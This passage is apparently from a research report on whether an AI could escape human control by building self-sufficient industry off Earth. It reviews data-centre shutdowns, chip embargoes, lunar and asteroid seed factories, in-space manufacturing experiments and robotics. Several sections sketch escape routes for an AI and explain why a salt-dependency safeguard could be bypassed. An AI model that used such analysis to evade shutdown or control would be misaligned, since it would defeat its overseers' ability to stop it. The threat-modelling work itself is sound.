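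Even a perfectly targeted power cut can harm people who use the same computers. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but the attacks on Yandex showed how many daily activities can depend on three of them. The more governments and companies rely on AI, the more harm a power cut can do. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) already treats uninterrupted computing as a national security priority, because a failure could put vital national functions at risk. That risk is a good reason to protect data centres, but it also makes it harder to decide to switch one off.

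Switching off a data centre causes less disruption when there is spare capacity elsewhere. Before the attacks, Yandex could switch off any one of its six data centres and move the work to the other five. After the third strike it had no spare capacity left, and losing another site would have made the crisis worse. Yandex's drills were meant for accidents, but being able to do without any one data centre would be just as useful to someone who had to shut down the AI inside it.

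Withholding new chips is more selective still, since a seller can refuse one customer and keep supplying the rest. Russia's difficulty in replacing its A100s shows this can work against a whole country. But it works slowly, because a customer's existing chips can keep running for years.

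## Design studies: building an industry on a barren body

An AI that left Earth would be out of reach of anyone who wanted to cut its power, but it would need an industry of its own before its hardware wore out. Engineers have been designing such industries for the Moon and the asteroids for about fifty years, usually to give people solar power, spacecraft or somewhere to live, but nobody has built one.

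Four designs cover most of the range. The 1980 NASA summer study, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath, proposed a complete factory that would copy itself on the Moon. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes landing a much smaller set of machines and improving it over several generations. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a small spacecraft that would copy its structure but bring its electronics from Earth. Ellery would do without modern electronics and use only what a factory could make from lunar rock.

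| Design | Mass sent | Power | Time | Closure | Chips | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA seed factory | 100 tons | 1.7 MW | One year per copy | 100% of materials, as a goal | Made on site in a 7-ton plant | On-site computer, people on Earth or both |
| Step-by-step lunar industry | 12 tons (slow case) or 41 tons (fast case) | 64 kW for the first set | About 20 years | Rises to 100% | From Earth until the fifth generation | People on Earth at first, then the machines |
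| Small asteroid probe | Under 100 kg, plus kits of parts | 18 m² of solar cells | Not estimated | About 70% | Always from Earth | Partly from Earth |
| Vacuum-tube seed | 1 ton, as an example | Not estimated | Not estimated | Nearly 100% | None; tubes made on site | Simple electronic neural networks |

### A factory that copies itself

The NASA factory would start as a disc 120 metres across. Robots would melt the ground into a floor of basalt slabs. They would also dig up regolith (the loose dust and broken rock that cover the Moon) and carry it to a chemical plant, which would separate the elements with hydrofluoric acid. Other machines would cast and cut parts, and robots would assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setting up, the factory would make new equipment equal to its own mass every year.

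The 100 tons and the one year are assumptions. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same design, chose 100 tons partly because they thought NASA could land it and partly because some of the equipment couldn't shrink much further. The figure also fell between earlier estimates, which ran from 15 to 433 tons. They then added up the mass of the machinery and found that it roughly fitted the 100 tons.

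The power figure is less certain. Freitas and Zachary's estimates run from 0.47 to 11.5 MW, with a nominal value of 1.7 MW. At noon the roof would catch about 15 MW of sunlight, so ordinary solar cells could supply 1.7 MW but would fall far short of 11.5 MW.

Freitas and Zachary also calculated that the factory's output could reach a million tons a year within ten years. They assumed all existing factories would work together to build each new one, so a hundred factories would finish another in under four days. If each factory built only its own copy, ten years would still give 512 factories and about 51,000 tons a year.

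Freitas and Merkle describe complete closure of materials and parts as the team's design goal. The team's most detailed work was on materials. They listed the elements the factory needed and checked that lunar soil contained enough of each. They didn't show that the factory could make all its parts. Freitas and Gilbreath say that a full check would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so they argued instead from a list of common components such as bolts, springs and pipes.

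The study's appendix, *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, assumes that a typical part weighs 100 grams, which gives the seed about a million parts. One casting robot would have to shape a mould every 30 seconds all year round, including during the lunar nights, when the factory's solar roof produces no power. Without a large store of energy, building a copy would take about two years.

### A chip plant that weighs seven tons

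The chip plant estimate matters most to an AI, but it is the least well supported. Freitas and Gilbreath give the plant a mass of 7 tons and a power draw of "perhaps 20 kW", citing a personal communication for both figures.

| | 1980 lunar plant | Modern equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 7 tons | Over 150 tons for one of the newest EUV machines |
| Power | 20 kW | Up to about 1,160 kW for one EUV machine, and about 230 MW for a fab with 20 of them |
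| Water | 1.8 tons a year, if the seed used all its hydrogen for water | 18,000 tons a day for TSMC's first Arizona fab, part of it recycled |
| Transistors | 29,000 in a typical processor of the time | 208 billion in a B200 |

This comparison is a little unfair because a lunar factory wouldn't need a commercial fab's output or its finest patterns. But the equipment for advanced chips doesn't shrink in proportion to demand, and some of it is about as complicated as the entire lunar seed. The laser alone in an EUV machine has more than 450,000 parts, nearly half the number the NASA team expected in its whole factory.

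Seven tons looks optimistic even for 1980s chips. Freitas and Zachary estimate that a full description of the seed would take up 272 gigabits. The best memory chips on sale at the time held 64 kilobits, so storing the description would take about four million chips. To copy itself in a year, the factory would have to make eight working memory chips a minute, as well as all its processors. Tape could hold most of the data, but then the factory would also have to make tape drives.

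Those 272 gigabits are 34 gigabytes, about half the size of a language model with 70 billion parameters, so a large AI running the factory would take up more memory than the factory's complete plans.

### Importing chips until late in the process

Metzger and colleagues would start with less than a complete factory. Their first set of machines weighs 7.7 tons and includes five small diggers, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It makes 4 kg of parts an hour, or about 25 tons a year if it runs 70% of the time. Freitas and Merkle quote an earlier plan for a starter kit of similar size, with two robots and a small furnace under remote control from Earth.

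The second generation is worse than the first. The printers have only crude alloys, so the new machines need to be 2.5 times as heavy. Metzger and colleagues compare the process to restarting with the technology of the 1700s and working forward to the 2000s, but with the knowledge already available.

| Generation | What it can make | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines come from Earth | People, mostly from Earth |
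| 2 | The same, in larger amounts | Boxed electronics come from Earth | People on Earth |
| 2.5 | Plastics, rubber and some chemicals | Makes crude components, imports the boxes | People on Earth |
| 3 | More chemicals, simple fabrics | Makes circuit boards, imports the chips | People on Earth, with tests of autonomy |
| 4 | Advanced materials, lithography machines | Still uses imported chips | Machines under close supervision |
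| 5 | Robots and spacecraft in quantity | Makes its own chips | Machines under loose supervision |
| 6 | Everything it needs | Makes all its own electronics | Machines, almost entirely |

In the slow case, the machines are idle half the time, and a total of 12 tons landed from Earth grows to 156 tons of equipment on the Moon, along with 60 humanoid robots. In the fast case, 41 tons landed from Earth grow to as much as 40,000 tons, with up to 100,000 robots.

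The spreadsheet behind these totals balances mass, energy and production time. Some of its inputs are fairly reliable, since the team had built and field-tested small excavators and oxygen plants. Others are optimistic, such as the assumption that each printer makes 0.5 kg of parts an hour, when commercial machines in 2012 made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the 2012 speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Some metal printers on Earth now deposit several kilograms an hour, so speed may have become a smaller problem than precision.

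The most important assumption, which the spreadsheet doesn't test, is that the fourth generation can make lithography machines. Metzger and colleagues expected that after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build these machines on the Moon "as easily as human workers build them on Earth". But they are hard to build on Earth, where Zeiss spends months on a single mirror and China has spent years trying to copy the whole machine.

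The shares of electronics made locally (90% in generation 3, then 95%, 99% and finally 100%) are also targets. Metzger and colleagues suggest slowing the growth if the machines miss them, to keep down the cost of imports.

### Smaller and simpler machines

Borgue and Hein's probe would mine asteroids by scooping up material with a robotic arm. A 5 kg printer would shape a paste of metal powder and organic binder, which the probe would then heat until the metal fused. By their breakdown, the probe could copy 47 kg of its 70 kg mass. The other 23 kg, which includes the computers, sensors, radios, solar cells and nearly all the wiring, would have to come from Earth for every copy.

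Borgue and Hein estimate that this saves only 2 kg per copy, since an ordinary probe, without the mining and printing equipment, would weigh 25 kg and the kit for a copy weighs 23 kg. They estimate that the self-copying version becomes cheaper to launch after about 17 copies. They thought someone could build it within ten years, though they admit leaving out much of the detail of how it would copy itself.

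The probe also has too little power to run a large AI. In the main asteroid belt, where sunlight is about a seventh as strong as at Earth, its solar cells might produce 500 to 700 watts, while a single B200 GPU uses about 1,000.

Ellery starts with the electric motor. He argues that a 3D printer that can make motors can make most other machines, since a lathe, a pump or a rover is largely an arrangement of motors. Vacuum tubes would provide the electronics. They can be very durable, and one BBC transmitter tube ran for 232,592 hours between 1935 and 1961. His 1-ton seed is an example for a cost calculation, and he doesn't derive its mass from a list of equipment.

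Ellery also proposes deliberately keeping his factory dependent on Earth. Some of its chemistry needs sodium and chlorine, which he would supply as salt from Earth, so that people could stop the machines from multiplying by withholding it. This safeguard looks weak against a capable AI. Freitas and Gilbreath calculated that the 4,000 tons of soil their factory would process each year could yield up to 12 tons of sodium and 80 kg of chlorine. An AI that redesigned Ellery's factory to extract these elements would no longer need the salt.

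More recent work is less specific about chips. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that robots can put up towers, tanks, shielding and imported reactors well before they can make the working parts inside them. It treats growth from imported modules as a useful intermediate stage and finds no general reason why local manufacturing should be impossible. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) also expects a long period of importing high-value parts, and considers a machine civilisation in space achievable over several decades to a century. That range is a judgement based on expected improvements in robotics, not on a parts list.

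*Mars Seed* (2026) describes a system that uses living organisms to turn Martian air, ice and soil into habitats. Equipment for the biological process makes up only about 15% of the landed mass and uses less than 10% of the power. Most of the rest supports the organism, notably a fission power supply for capturing carbon from the air. Similarly, a chip plant's gas, water and power systems could easily outweigh the machines that make the chips.

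### Rock, cold and dust

*Ore.* On Earth, hot water and other geological processes have concentrated metals such as copper into veins that miners can follow. The Moon has had very little water, so a factory would have to extract many elements from ordinary soil. Freitas and Zachary measure the effort with an extraction ratio,

R = O / (E × I)

where O is an element's share of the finished equipment, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the plant manages to extract. If copper made up 1% of a machine and 10 parts per million of the soil, and the plant extracted 93% of it, R would be about 1,075. The plant would have to process more than a ton of soil for each kilogram of machine.

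The element that is scarcest in the soil relative to the amount needed determines how much soil the whole factory must process. Freitas and Zachary calculated that equipment with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of equipment. Their own design uses only 18 elements and needs 45 kg. In both cases, the first 90% of the equipment's mass needs no more than about 14 kg of soil per kilogram, so most of the digging is for the last few per cent.

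Asteroids have richer material, but a single asteroid may not have everything the probe needs. Borgue and Hein would get their metal powder from metallic asteroids and their binder from carbon-rich ones, so even making the printing paste might mean visiting two asteroids. Their probe would also have to mine in almost no gravity. The two missions they cite as successes, Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx, brought back about 5 grams and 122 grams.

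The NASA factory's 4,000 tons of soil would contain only about 400 kg each of carbon and nitrogen and 200 kg of hydrogen. Hydrogen is in the shortest supply relative to need, because the factory uses it for water, ammonia and several acids. The team's budget uses 95% of the hydrogen and leaves 5% for losses, so one serious leak could stop production. To save carbon, Ellery would use silicone plastics, and only where a machine needs a flexible material, such as wire insulation.

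Metzger and colleagues face an easier problem because scientists have since found ice near the lunar poles that contains all three elements. But much of the ice lies in craters that sunlight never reaches, so the miners would need power from elsewhere.

Away from the poles, darkness on the Moon lasts about two weeks. Running the NASA factory at 1.7 MW through one night would take about 600 megawatt-hours. Storing that energy at 200 watt-hours per kilogram would require roughly 3,000 tons of batteries, 30 times the mass of the seed. Even a single AI accelerator, at 1.4 kW, would need about 2.5 tons of batteries.

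The machines could shut down at night, but this slows growth a lot. In Metzger and colleagues' model, a site near a pole could work 70% of the time and one nearer the equator 40%, and the difference cuts growth more than tenfold. Ellery would store energy in flywheels, though they usually hold less per kilogram than batteries.

Nuclear power would solve the problem if somebody could supply the reactor. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) argues that machines could build one from lunar resources, modelled on Britain's Magnox reactors. Full-sized Magnox reactors used more than a thousand tons of graphite, which is carbon. Extracting that much carbon would take at least 10 million tons of lunar soil at the concentration the NASA team assumed. A smaller reactor, polar ice or the remains of carbon-rich asteroids might make the idea more practical.

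A factory with no air or river to carry heat away has to radiate nearly all of it. A flat panel at 27 °C radiates about 830 watts per square metre of panel, counting both sides, if it faces only cold space. The NASA factory would need around 2,000 square metres of these panels for its 1.7 MW, and more wherever they faced the Sun or the hot lunar ground. A panel the size of a small room's floor would be enough for an AI on one server, but a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need about 17 hectares of panels.

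Lunar dust is sharp, clings to surfaces and wears out seals and bearings. Ellery leaves it out of his 2016 study because every lunar project has to deal with it. Chipmaking is especially sensitive to dust because a speck can ruin a circuit. Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tons of construction machinery, built on the Moon, to put up dust-free laboratories for chipmaking. That machinery has more than ten times the mass of their first set of equipment.

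### Launching and landing

Delivering 100 tons to the Moon would have taken about 14 Apollo landings, even counting the lander and its fuel for leaving again as cargo, because a lunar module weighed about 7 tons at touchdown. Freitas and Zachary had very roughly estimated four missions.

| Lander | Cargo per flight | Flights for 12 tons | Flights for 41 tons | Flights for 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
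| Firefly's Blue Ghost, as flown in 2025 | 94 kg | 128 | 437 | 1,064 |
| Blue Origin's Blue Moon Mark 1, by design | 3 tons | 4 | 14 | 34 |
| SpaceX's Starship, as a target | 100 tons | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the first row shows what a lander has actually delivered. A lunar Starship would also have to refuel in orbit, probably from ten or more tanker flights. If it works as SpaceX hopes, the main obstacle would be building a seed rather than delivering its mass, even for the NASA seed.

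Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one ton near the lunar poles requires about 4 tons in low Earth orbit, so landing their 12 tons would mean launching about 48 tons. They estimate that launch to orbit would cost about half a billion dollars at the prices of the time, excluding the landers, development and staff on Earth.

Asteroids in the main belt are much harder to supply. In the same plan, the lunar industry eventually sends 72 tons of equipment towards Ceres in six ships, which burn about 1,400 tons of propellant. This seed equipment is six times as heavy as everything Earth lands on the Moon in the slow case.

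A launch also uses many human systems in a short time. Factories build and test the engines, and industrial plants liquefy the oxygen and fuel. Technicians attach the cargo and prepare the pad. Regulators license the flight, and safety staff or an automatic system can destroy the rocket if it goes off course. After launch, operators communicate with the spacecraft through large antennas on Earth. An AI could hire or deceive a launch company instead of owning these systems, but they would all have to work on launch day.

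The software is the easy part to send. In 2013 NASA tested a laser link that could transmit 20 megabits a second from Earth to a spacecraft orbiting the Moon. At that speed, sending a 70-gigabyte model to a computer there would take about eight hours.

### What a more capable AI would change

Borgue and Hein name immature AI as the most prominent constraint on their design. They kept the probe small because they thought no AI in 2020 could manage large mining and manufacturing operations, and they left some navigation to people on Earth. They expected better AI to make factories of hundreds of tons possible.

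The design by Metzger and colleagues relied less on AI, because people on Earth would operate the robots at first. Operators could work around the round-trip signal delay of about 2.5 seconds by practising each movement in a simulation. Remote operation would need more and more operators as the industry grew, and it wouldn't work in the asteroid belt. By the end of the lunar phase, the robots would have to learn from success and failure about as well as a mouse does.

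Their model also gives a rough idea of how the robots' speed affects the mass that must be landed from Earth. If the robots took three times as long as expected to assemble each machine, keeping to the schedule would require about 83 tons. If they took a third of the expected time, 12 tons would be enough. An AI that could get this much more work out of the same robots would therefore reduce the mass by a factor of about seven. With slow robots, the alternative to landing more mass is a delay of six to eight years.

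Progress since then has been uneven. AI systems now plan and carry out long technical projects in software, but the robots Meta is testing in a data centre still need people to open doors for them. Ellery argued in 2025 that language models lack the connection to the physical world that a starship would need, and he prefers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Even if he is wrong about the method, he could still be right that AI systems have less physical skill than skill in software.

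A brilliant AI could also redesign a factory to use fewer elements, invent a simpler way of making chips or recover from failures that its designers hadn't foreseen. These would be large gains, but the AI would still have to carry out its ideas with the furnaces, printers and spare parts that had landed with it.

### Three ways to leave

*A computer and a power supply.* If an AI escaped on a probe with eight accelerators, about 35 square metres of good solar panels could power them near Earth's distance from the Sun. If each accelerator had the six-year mean life used earlier, the last would fail after about 16 years on average, assuming the rest of the server kept working and radiation did no extra damage. Spares kept switched off could extend this. The Voyager probes ran for more than 45 years, though on far simpler electronics.

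The AI could spend those years thinking, writing software and sending messages, but it couldn't add any chips. The sceptical argument holds for this kind of escape, even if the probe lands on an asteroid full of silicon and metal.

Metzger and colleagues' slow case is the most favourable to an AI travelling alone on a probe with a seed factory. Its 12 tons include all the electronics that Earth would send over the whole period, so an AI could in principle carry everything from the start and need no further deliveries. If every assumption in the model held, the claim that a fleeing AI could not develop would be wrong.

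The long wait for new chips would be a problem for the AI. Its own computers would add to the 12 tons, and fewer than 4% of the chips in continuous use would still work after 20 years. If the printers ran at their 2012 speed and each of six generations took ten years, about one chip in 20,000 would last the full 60 years. The AI could keep most of its chips in storage and run a small system for decades, but it would have less intelligence available for the hardest engineering.

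It would also have to choose its spare parts before it knew what would break. Without a supply line to deliver a missing part a few months later, leaving out a valve could end the project.

*A seed with continued support from Earth.* Most of the designs are supposed to work this way, and it is by far the most plausible of the three. Companies may also pay for it. eWeek's *SpaceX Envisions Robots Building AI Satellite Factories on the Moon* (2026) reports that Elon Musk told investors of a plan to ship large amounts of equipment to the Moon and have robots build automated factories there. An AI running such a base could receive chips with the ordinary cargo, so it wouldn't have to steal a rocket.

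The AI would still depend on whoever sent the cargo. If deliveries stopped during the third generation of Metzger and colleagues' plan, the base would have power, metal and circuit boards but no new chips to put on them. If they stopped after the fifth, the factories would be harmed less, because the base could then make chips for its robots. The AI might still be unable to replace its own chips, since Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to have fewer transistors in the same space than chips from Earth. They leave the improvement to later generations, which they didn't model, so their industry could become self-sufficient years before it could make an AI accelerator.

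## Experiments: which pieces of an independent industry have been shown to work

Engineers have built small versions of several machines these designs require. Most of the tests took place on Earth, used imitation lunar soil and lasted hours or days, with the engineers nearby.

### Oxygen from air and rock

The best result from another world came from MOXIE, a device about the size of a microwave oven inside NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. A compressor drew in the thin Martian air, and an electric current split the carbon dioxide into oxygen and carbon monoxide at around 800 °C. JPL's *NASA's Oxygen-Generating Experiment MOXIE Completes Mars Mission* (2023) gives the total output as 122 grams of oxygen in 16 runs. The peak rate was 12 grams an hour, twice the original goal, and the oxygen was at least 98% pure.

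Nobody touched MOXIE after launch, but people on Earth planned its runs and the rover had little power to spare. NASA describes one run in which it made oxygen for 70 minutes. If all sixteen runs had been that long, it would have run for less than 19 hours in more than two years. A human mission would need 100 to 200 times the capacity, according to *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*.

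MOXIE would not work on the Moon or an asteroid, because they have no air. The oxygen there is in the rock, and makes up about 45% of lunar regolith by mass. Extracting it leaves metal, which an AI would need, and oxygen also makes up most of the mass of rocket propellant.

The American company Sierra Space has built an automatic reactor that uses carbon to remove oxygen from soil. Concentrated light melts a patch of soil at about 1,800 °C. Methane breaks down on the hot surface, leaving carbon that combines with oxygen from the melt to form carbon monoxide. The surrounding soil stays solid and protects the reactor walls. A rake then pulls out the lump of slag, which contains metal.

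*Environmental Testing of a Fully Automated Carbothermal Reactor for Lunar Oxygen Production* (Haggerty, White and colleagues, 2025) reports four tests in a NASA vacuum chamber in the summer of 2024. The reactor weighed out its own soil and worked at temperatures down to −45 °C. In initial testing it extracted more than 20 grams of oxygen per kilowatt-hour of heat. The goal was 3.5 grams. The vacuum made no noticeable difference. At 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, a ton of oxygen takes about 50 megawatt-hours of heat, or a little under 6 kW supplied continuously for a year.

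The tests left out several steps. A laser replaced the Sun, no rover delivered the soil, and the oxygen came out combined with carbon, so two more machines would have to separate it. People also fixed a problem that an unattended machine would have had to solve by itself. The reactor's scales gave very noisy readings, which the team traced to the vacuum pumps shaking the whole chamber, so they switched the pumps off during each weighing.

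In a later test of the same reactor at NASA's Johnson Space Center, mirrors focused sunlight on simulated soil (White, Paz and colleagues, 2026, *Prototype Demonstration of an Integrated Solar Concentrator System and Carbothermal Reactor*). The soil gave off carbon monoxide, which confirmed that the reaction had worked.

Another method melts the soil and passes an electric current through it, which releases oxygen gas directly. It needs no carbon, which is scarce on the Moon. NASA and the company Lunar Resources heated 25 kg of simulated soil to 1,700 °C in a vacuum chamber in Florida and got both oxygen and metals. Tomaswick (2026), in *Zapping Moon Dirt With Electricity Could Keep Future Astronauts Breathing*, describes this work, which the team published in July 2026, as the first successful mass production of oxygen from simulated lunar soil by this method.

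Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, wants to make solar cells from soil. Its reactor separates iron, silicon and aluminium one after another by changing the voltage. Blue Origin (2023) says its process purifies the silicon to more than 99.999%, which is enough for solar cells. Silicon that only just met that figure would contain about 10,000 times more impurities than chipmakers can accept.

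Early in 2026 the journalist Paul Marks reported in *Aerospace America* that Blue Origin planned a complete run that year. Simulated soil would go into large vacuum chambers and a solar cell would come out, and the project's leader said "we won't have touched anything". The design had passed a NASA review, but that review judged the plans and is not an experimental result. Power is another difficulty. Blue Origin's separate oxygen system, Air Pioneer, needs about a megawatt, according to Heise's *Blue Origin extracts oxygen from regolith*. That is as much power as 700 AI accelerators use with their share of servers and cooling.

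Blue Origin does all its laboratory tests in Earth's gravity, and its engineers rely on simulations to predict what will happen on the Moon. Sierra Space's reactor moves soil with gravity and vibration. On a small asteroid, bubbles would hardly rise through molten rock and soil would hardly fall from a hopper, so both machines would need a serious redesign.

### Bricks, fibres and solar cells

Bricks are easier to make than metal because the soil only has to melt or fuse and then set. *Lunar Soil Brick Maker Advances Building on Moon* (Lin and Hong, 2025) describes a Chinese prototype that concentrates light more than 3,000 times and sends it through optical fibres to simulated soil, which melts at over 1,300 °C. Indoor tests used lamps instead of sunlight. *Laser-fused moon-dust 'Lego' bricks target extraterrestrial construction* (Coxworth, 2026) reports that a laser at the University of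 Arkansas fused simulated soil into blocks about a centimetre across with no binder.

Bricks made by people on Earth have been tested in space. CGTN's *China retrieves first batch of 'lunar soil bricks'* (2025) reports that 34 samples came back in good condition after a year outside China's space station. Farrant (2025) adds that the results could help researchers predict how such bricks would age over as long as 20 years. The next step would be to make them on the Moon, and *China to 3D-print bricks on the moon using lunar dirt in 2028* describes a plan to do so in 2028.

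Bricks would be less useful to an AI than to astronauts. They could shield computers from radiation and cover dusty ground, but the hard problems for an AI are metal, power and electronics.

A few experiments have used real lunar soil. This matters because small differences in composition change how soil melts and flows, and Haggerty and colleagues' simulant contained more quartz than the Moon's surface does. China's Chang'e-5 probe brought back only about 1.7 kg of soil. Researchers in Shanghai melted some of it and drew it into fibres 10 to 20 microns thick, according to Global Times' *Chinese academicians and experts unveil cutting-edge technologies for lunar research station construction* (2025). In the same article, the laboratory behind the brick maker says that any machine for the lunar surface must first be able to run reliably for a long time. China Daily's *Lunar soil fiber delivered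 to China's space station for testing* (2026) reports that fibre made from simulated soil went to the station in May 2026 for long-term exposure.

Researchers have also used concentrated light to release water from Chang'e-5 soil and fed the water straight into reactions that make oxygen and fuel, according to Space Daily's *Researchers extracted water directly from lunar soil in July 2025* (2026). Another team coated lunar soil with copper and used it as a catalyst to turn carbon dioxide into methane and oxygen. The team's robotic system can prepare the catalyst and run the process unattended, according to *Critical Electrochemistry Technologies Applicable in Space Exploration*. The process produced 2.3 millilitres of oxygen a minute, or less than 5 grams a day. Astronauts would breathe out plenty of carbon dioxide for it, but a base with only machines would need another source.

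Solar cells are the most encouraging result for an AI that can't bring much material with it. According to the University of Potsdam (2025), a German team built them on glass made from simulated lunar regolith, though it was unclear at first whether such impure glass would work. The cells converted 10% of the light into electricity. The Brighter Side of News' *Solar cells made from moon dust could power future space missions* reports a projected 23% with clearer glass.

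The light-absorbing layer is a perovskite, a synthetic crystal that would have to come from Earth. It is so thin that 1 kg of raw material covers 400 square metres, according to TaiyangNews' *Scientists Propose Solar Manufacturing Using Moon Dust*. At 10% efficiency, that area would produce about 55 kW in full sunlight, enough for about 40 accelerators, so a small stock would allow a lot of growth. But people made these cells in a laboratory, and a working panel also needs contacts and wiring. On Earth, perovskite cells have also tended to wear out much sooner than silicon ones.

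### Robots that copy themselves

In 2005 Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University built a robot from four identical 10 cm cubes. Each cube had a motor, electromagnets to grip its neighbours and a small computer with the assembly plan. The robot bent over, picked up fresh cubes and stacked them into a second robot in about two and a half minutes, and the copy could then make another. People supplied finished cubes at fixed points, and the robots drew their power from the table.

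Saul Griffith and colleagues at MIT came closer to von Neumann's sea of parts the same year. Their electronic tiles drifted at random on a surface like an air-hockey table. A string of five tiles caught passing tiles, rejected the wrong ones and formed a copy of itself. The tiles were supplied ready-made, like von Neumann's parts.

Living material can do something similar. In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that clumps of frog cells swept loose cells into piles, which grew into new clumps that could do the same. This lasted only a few generations, and researchers had to keep supplying loose cells. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might come from small, self-copying, partly biological machines before it comes from robots. The frog cells are far from that, because they made only more clumps.

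These experiments all belong to the easiest class in NASA's ranking, which is copying from finished parts. The RepRap, an open-source 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began developing at the University of Bath in 2005, starts from raw plastic instead. In 2008 an early model printed the plastic parts for a second printer. People assembled the second printer, which soon made a part for a third.

According to Ellery, a RepRap 3D printer can't make its own threaded metal rods, motors, electronics, computer or sensors. It also can't assemble its parts, mine its own materials or generate its own power. To copy itself in Ellery's sense, a printer would need a hand, wheels and a power supply as well as a better print head.

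He and his colleagues tried to print the motor, and their failures show how much harder a machine is to print than a shape. Their first motor used wires of a metal alloy that contract when heated. The printed plastic parts were so rough that they rubbed badly against each other, so the team remade them in aluminium and steel. The new version was strong but turned only about once a second, because the wires had to cool between pulls. The team then switched to an ordinary electric motor, whose core needs thin layers of steel with insulation between them. Their printer could handle only one material at a time, so it joined the steel layers with small struts, which would let stray currents flow and waste energy.

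Printers that combine materials have since reduced this problem. Engineers at MIT printed electronic switches from copper-doped plastic in 2024 and a linear motor from several materials in 2026, though the motor still needed magnetising after printing. The switches are a few hundred microns across, thousands of times the size of a modern transistor, so they could control a simple machine but not run a language model.

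### Factories with the lights off

Industrial robots have been building other robots at Fanuc's complex near Mount Fuji since 2001. They build about 50 a day and can run unsupervised for up to 30 days, long enough to build about 1,500. At that rate, a production line that used 1,000 robots could build another 1,000 in 20 days.

Those 20 days are a misleading doubling time because they cover only the last stages of manufacture. Castings, bearings, chips and electricity come from outside, and people design the products, plan the work, maintain the machines and repair whatever has gone wrong by the end of the month. The robots also don't build the factory's power supply or the fab that makes their controllers.

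Other unstaffed factories have similar limits. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that it says can run around the clock without production workers and make more than ten million phones a year. The chips and screens arrive finished, and engineers look after the machines. A Philips plant in the Netherlands has used 128 robots to make electric razors, with nine people checking quality.

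Ellery says automated factories work by controlling their surroundings to reduce surprises. This is why Fanuc could run a factory unattended long before modern AI, and why a factory can run alone for a month and still cope badly with a flood or a missing part. Automation can also go too far. In 2018 Elon Musk admitted that "humans are underrated", and Tesla removed an elaborate conveyor system that was slowing production of its Model 3.

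### General-purpose robots

An industry without people would need robots that can deal with surprises. Humanoids are the usual candidates because mines, power stations and factories are already built for human bodies. Cotra says manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of them, but that they aren't very useful yet. The Chinese company AgiBot says it completed its 5,000th robot in December 2025 and its 10,000th in March 2026.

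Most of the published results come from the robots' makers, who choose what to show. They are still impressive in places:

- *Movement.* In April 2026 a robot from the phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record.
- *Dexterity.* In January 2026 the American company Figure showed a humanoid emptying and refilling a dishwasher by itself, a task of about four minutes that combined walking with handling dishes. The robot could also unscrew bottle caps and pick out single pills.
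- *Unfamiliar tasks.* In April 2026 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that a robot could use an air fryer, which hardly appeared in its training data, once people had talked it through the steps.
- *Repair.* Besides Meta's cable-swapping robots, there is UBTech's Walker S2, which changes its own battery in about three minutes.

The robot maker Figure has published one of the more detailed records of robots doing factory work. Its robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months in 2025. They ran for about 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding, about one every 50 seconds. People supervised and repaired them. Figure said the forearm failed most often because it packs motors, wiring and cooling into a small space.

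It did not publish the average time between failures, and few makers of humanoids do. Makers of fixed industrial arms often quote tens of thousands of hours. Without comparable figures for humanoids, outsiders cannot calculate how many robots it would take to keep a thousand others running.

### Bodies or minds?

Cotra and Lee disagree about what limits these robots. Cotra leans towards software, which she thinks was also what limited self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots much more useful almost immediately.

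Lee thinks robot bodies are further behind. Picking something up without crushing it is harder for a robot than dancing, because robots can't match the human hand's many touch sensors and precise control of force. He also worries that batteries last only an hour or two and that robots need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal small cuts by itself.

Collier, their interviewer, raised an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks. As she understood it, robots lack the sensors to record what a human hand feels, so there is no suitable data to train them on. She also gave the usual reply, that robots could use other sensors, just as many self-driving cars use lasers and radar because their cameras see less well than human eyes.

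Remote control separates the two explanations fairly well. If a robot can do a job when a person steers it but not by itself, the limit is its software rather than its body. In 2024 researchers at Stanford built Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms and simple grippers, for about $32,000. With a person guiding it, it could cook a meal and do laundry. By itself it could do only a handful of tasks that people had demonstrated dozens of times. This supports Cotra's view, at least for housework.

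Surgical robots support both of them. Surgeons have stitched delicate tissue for over 20 years with da Vinci robots, most of which give them little or no sense of touch, so delicate work doesn't always require a good sense of touch. But a da Vinci system costs around two million dollars, and the hospital must replace many of its instruments after 10 to 18 operations. Lee could fairly cite this as support for his point about durability and cost.

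Simple arithmetic shows why durability matters so much without people. Suppose a robot works for H hours between failures and each repair takes R hours of another robot's time. Then the share of all robot labour that goes on repairs is

s = R / H

If robots fail every 40 working hours and each repair takes another robot 4 hours, repairs use 10% of the workforce's time. If each repair took 40 hours, the robots would do nothing but repair each other. Parts could run out even sooner. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week. People or machines would have to make it 52 new motors a year, about as many as some humanoids contain in total.

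Lee allows that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. That would be a huge undertaking on Earth, but everything on a barren body such as an asteroid would be new anyway, so its builders could design it for clumsy robots from the start. They couldn't design away dust, cold and wear in the same way. Lee's point about hands therefore matters somewhat less for an AI on an asteroid, and his point about repair matters somewhat more.

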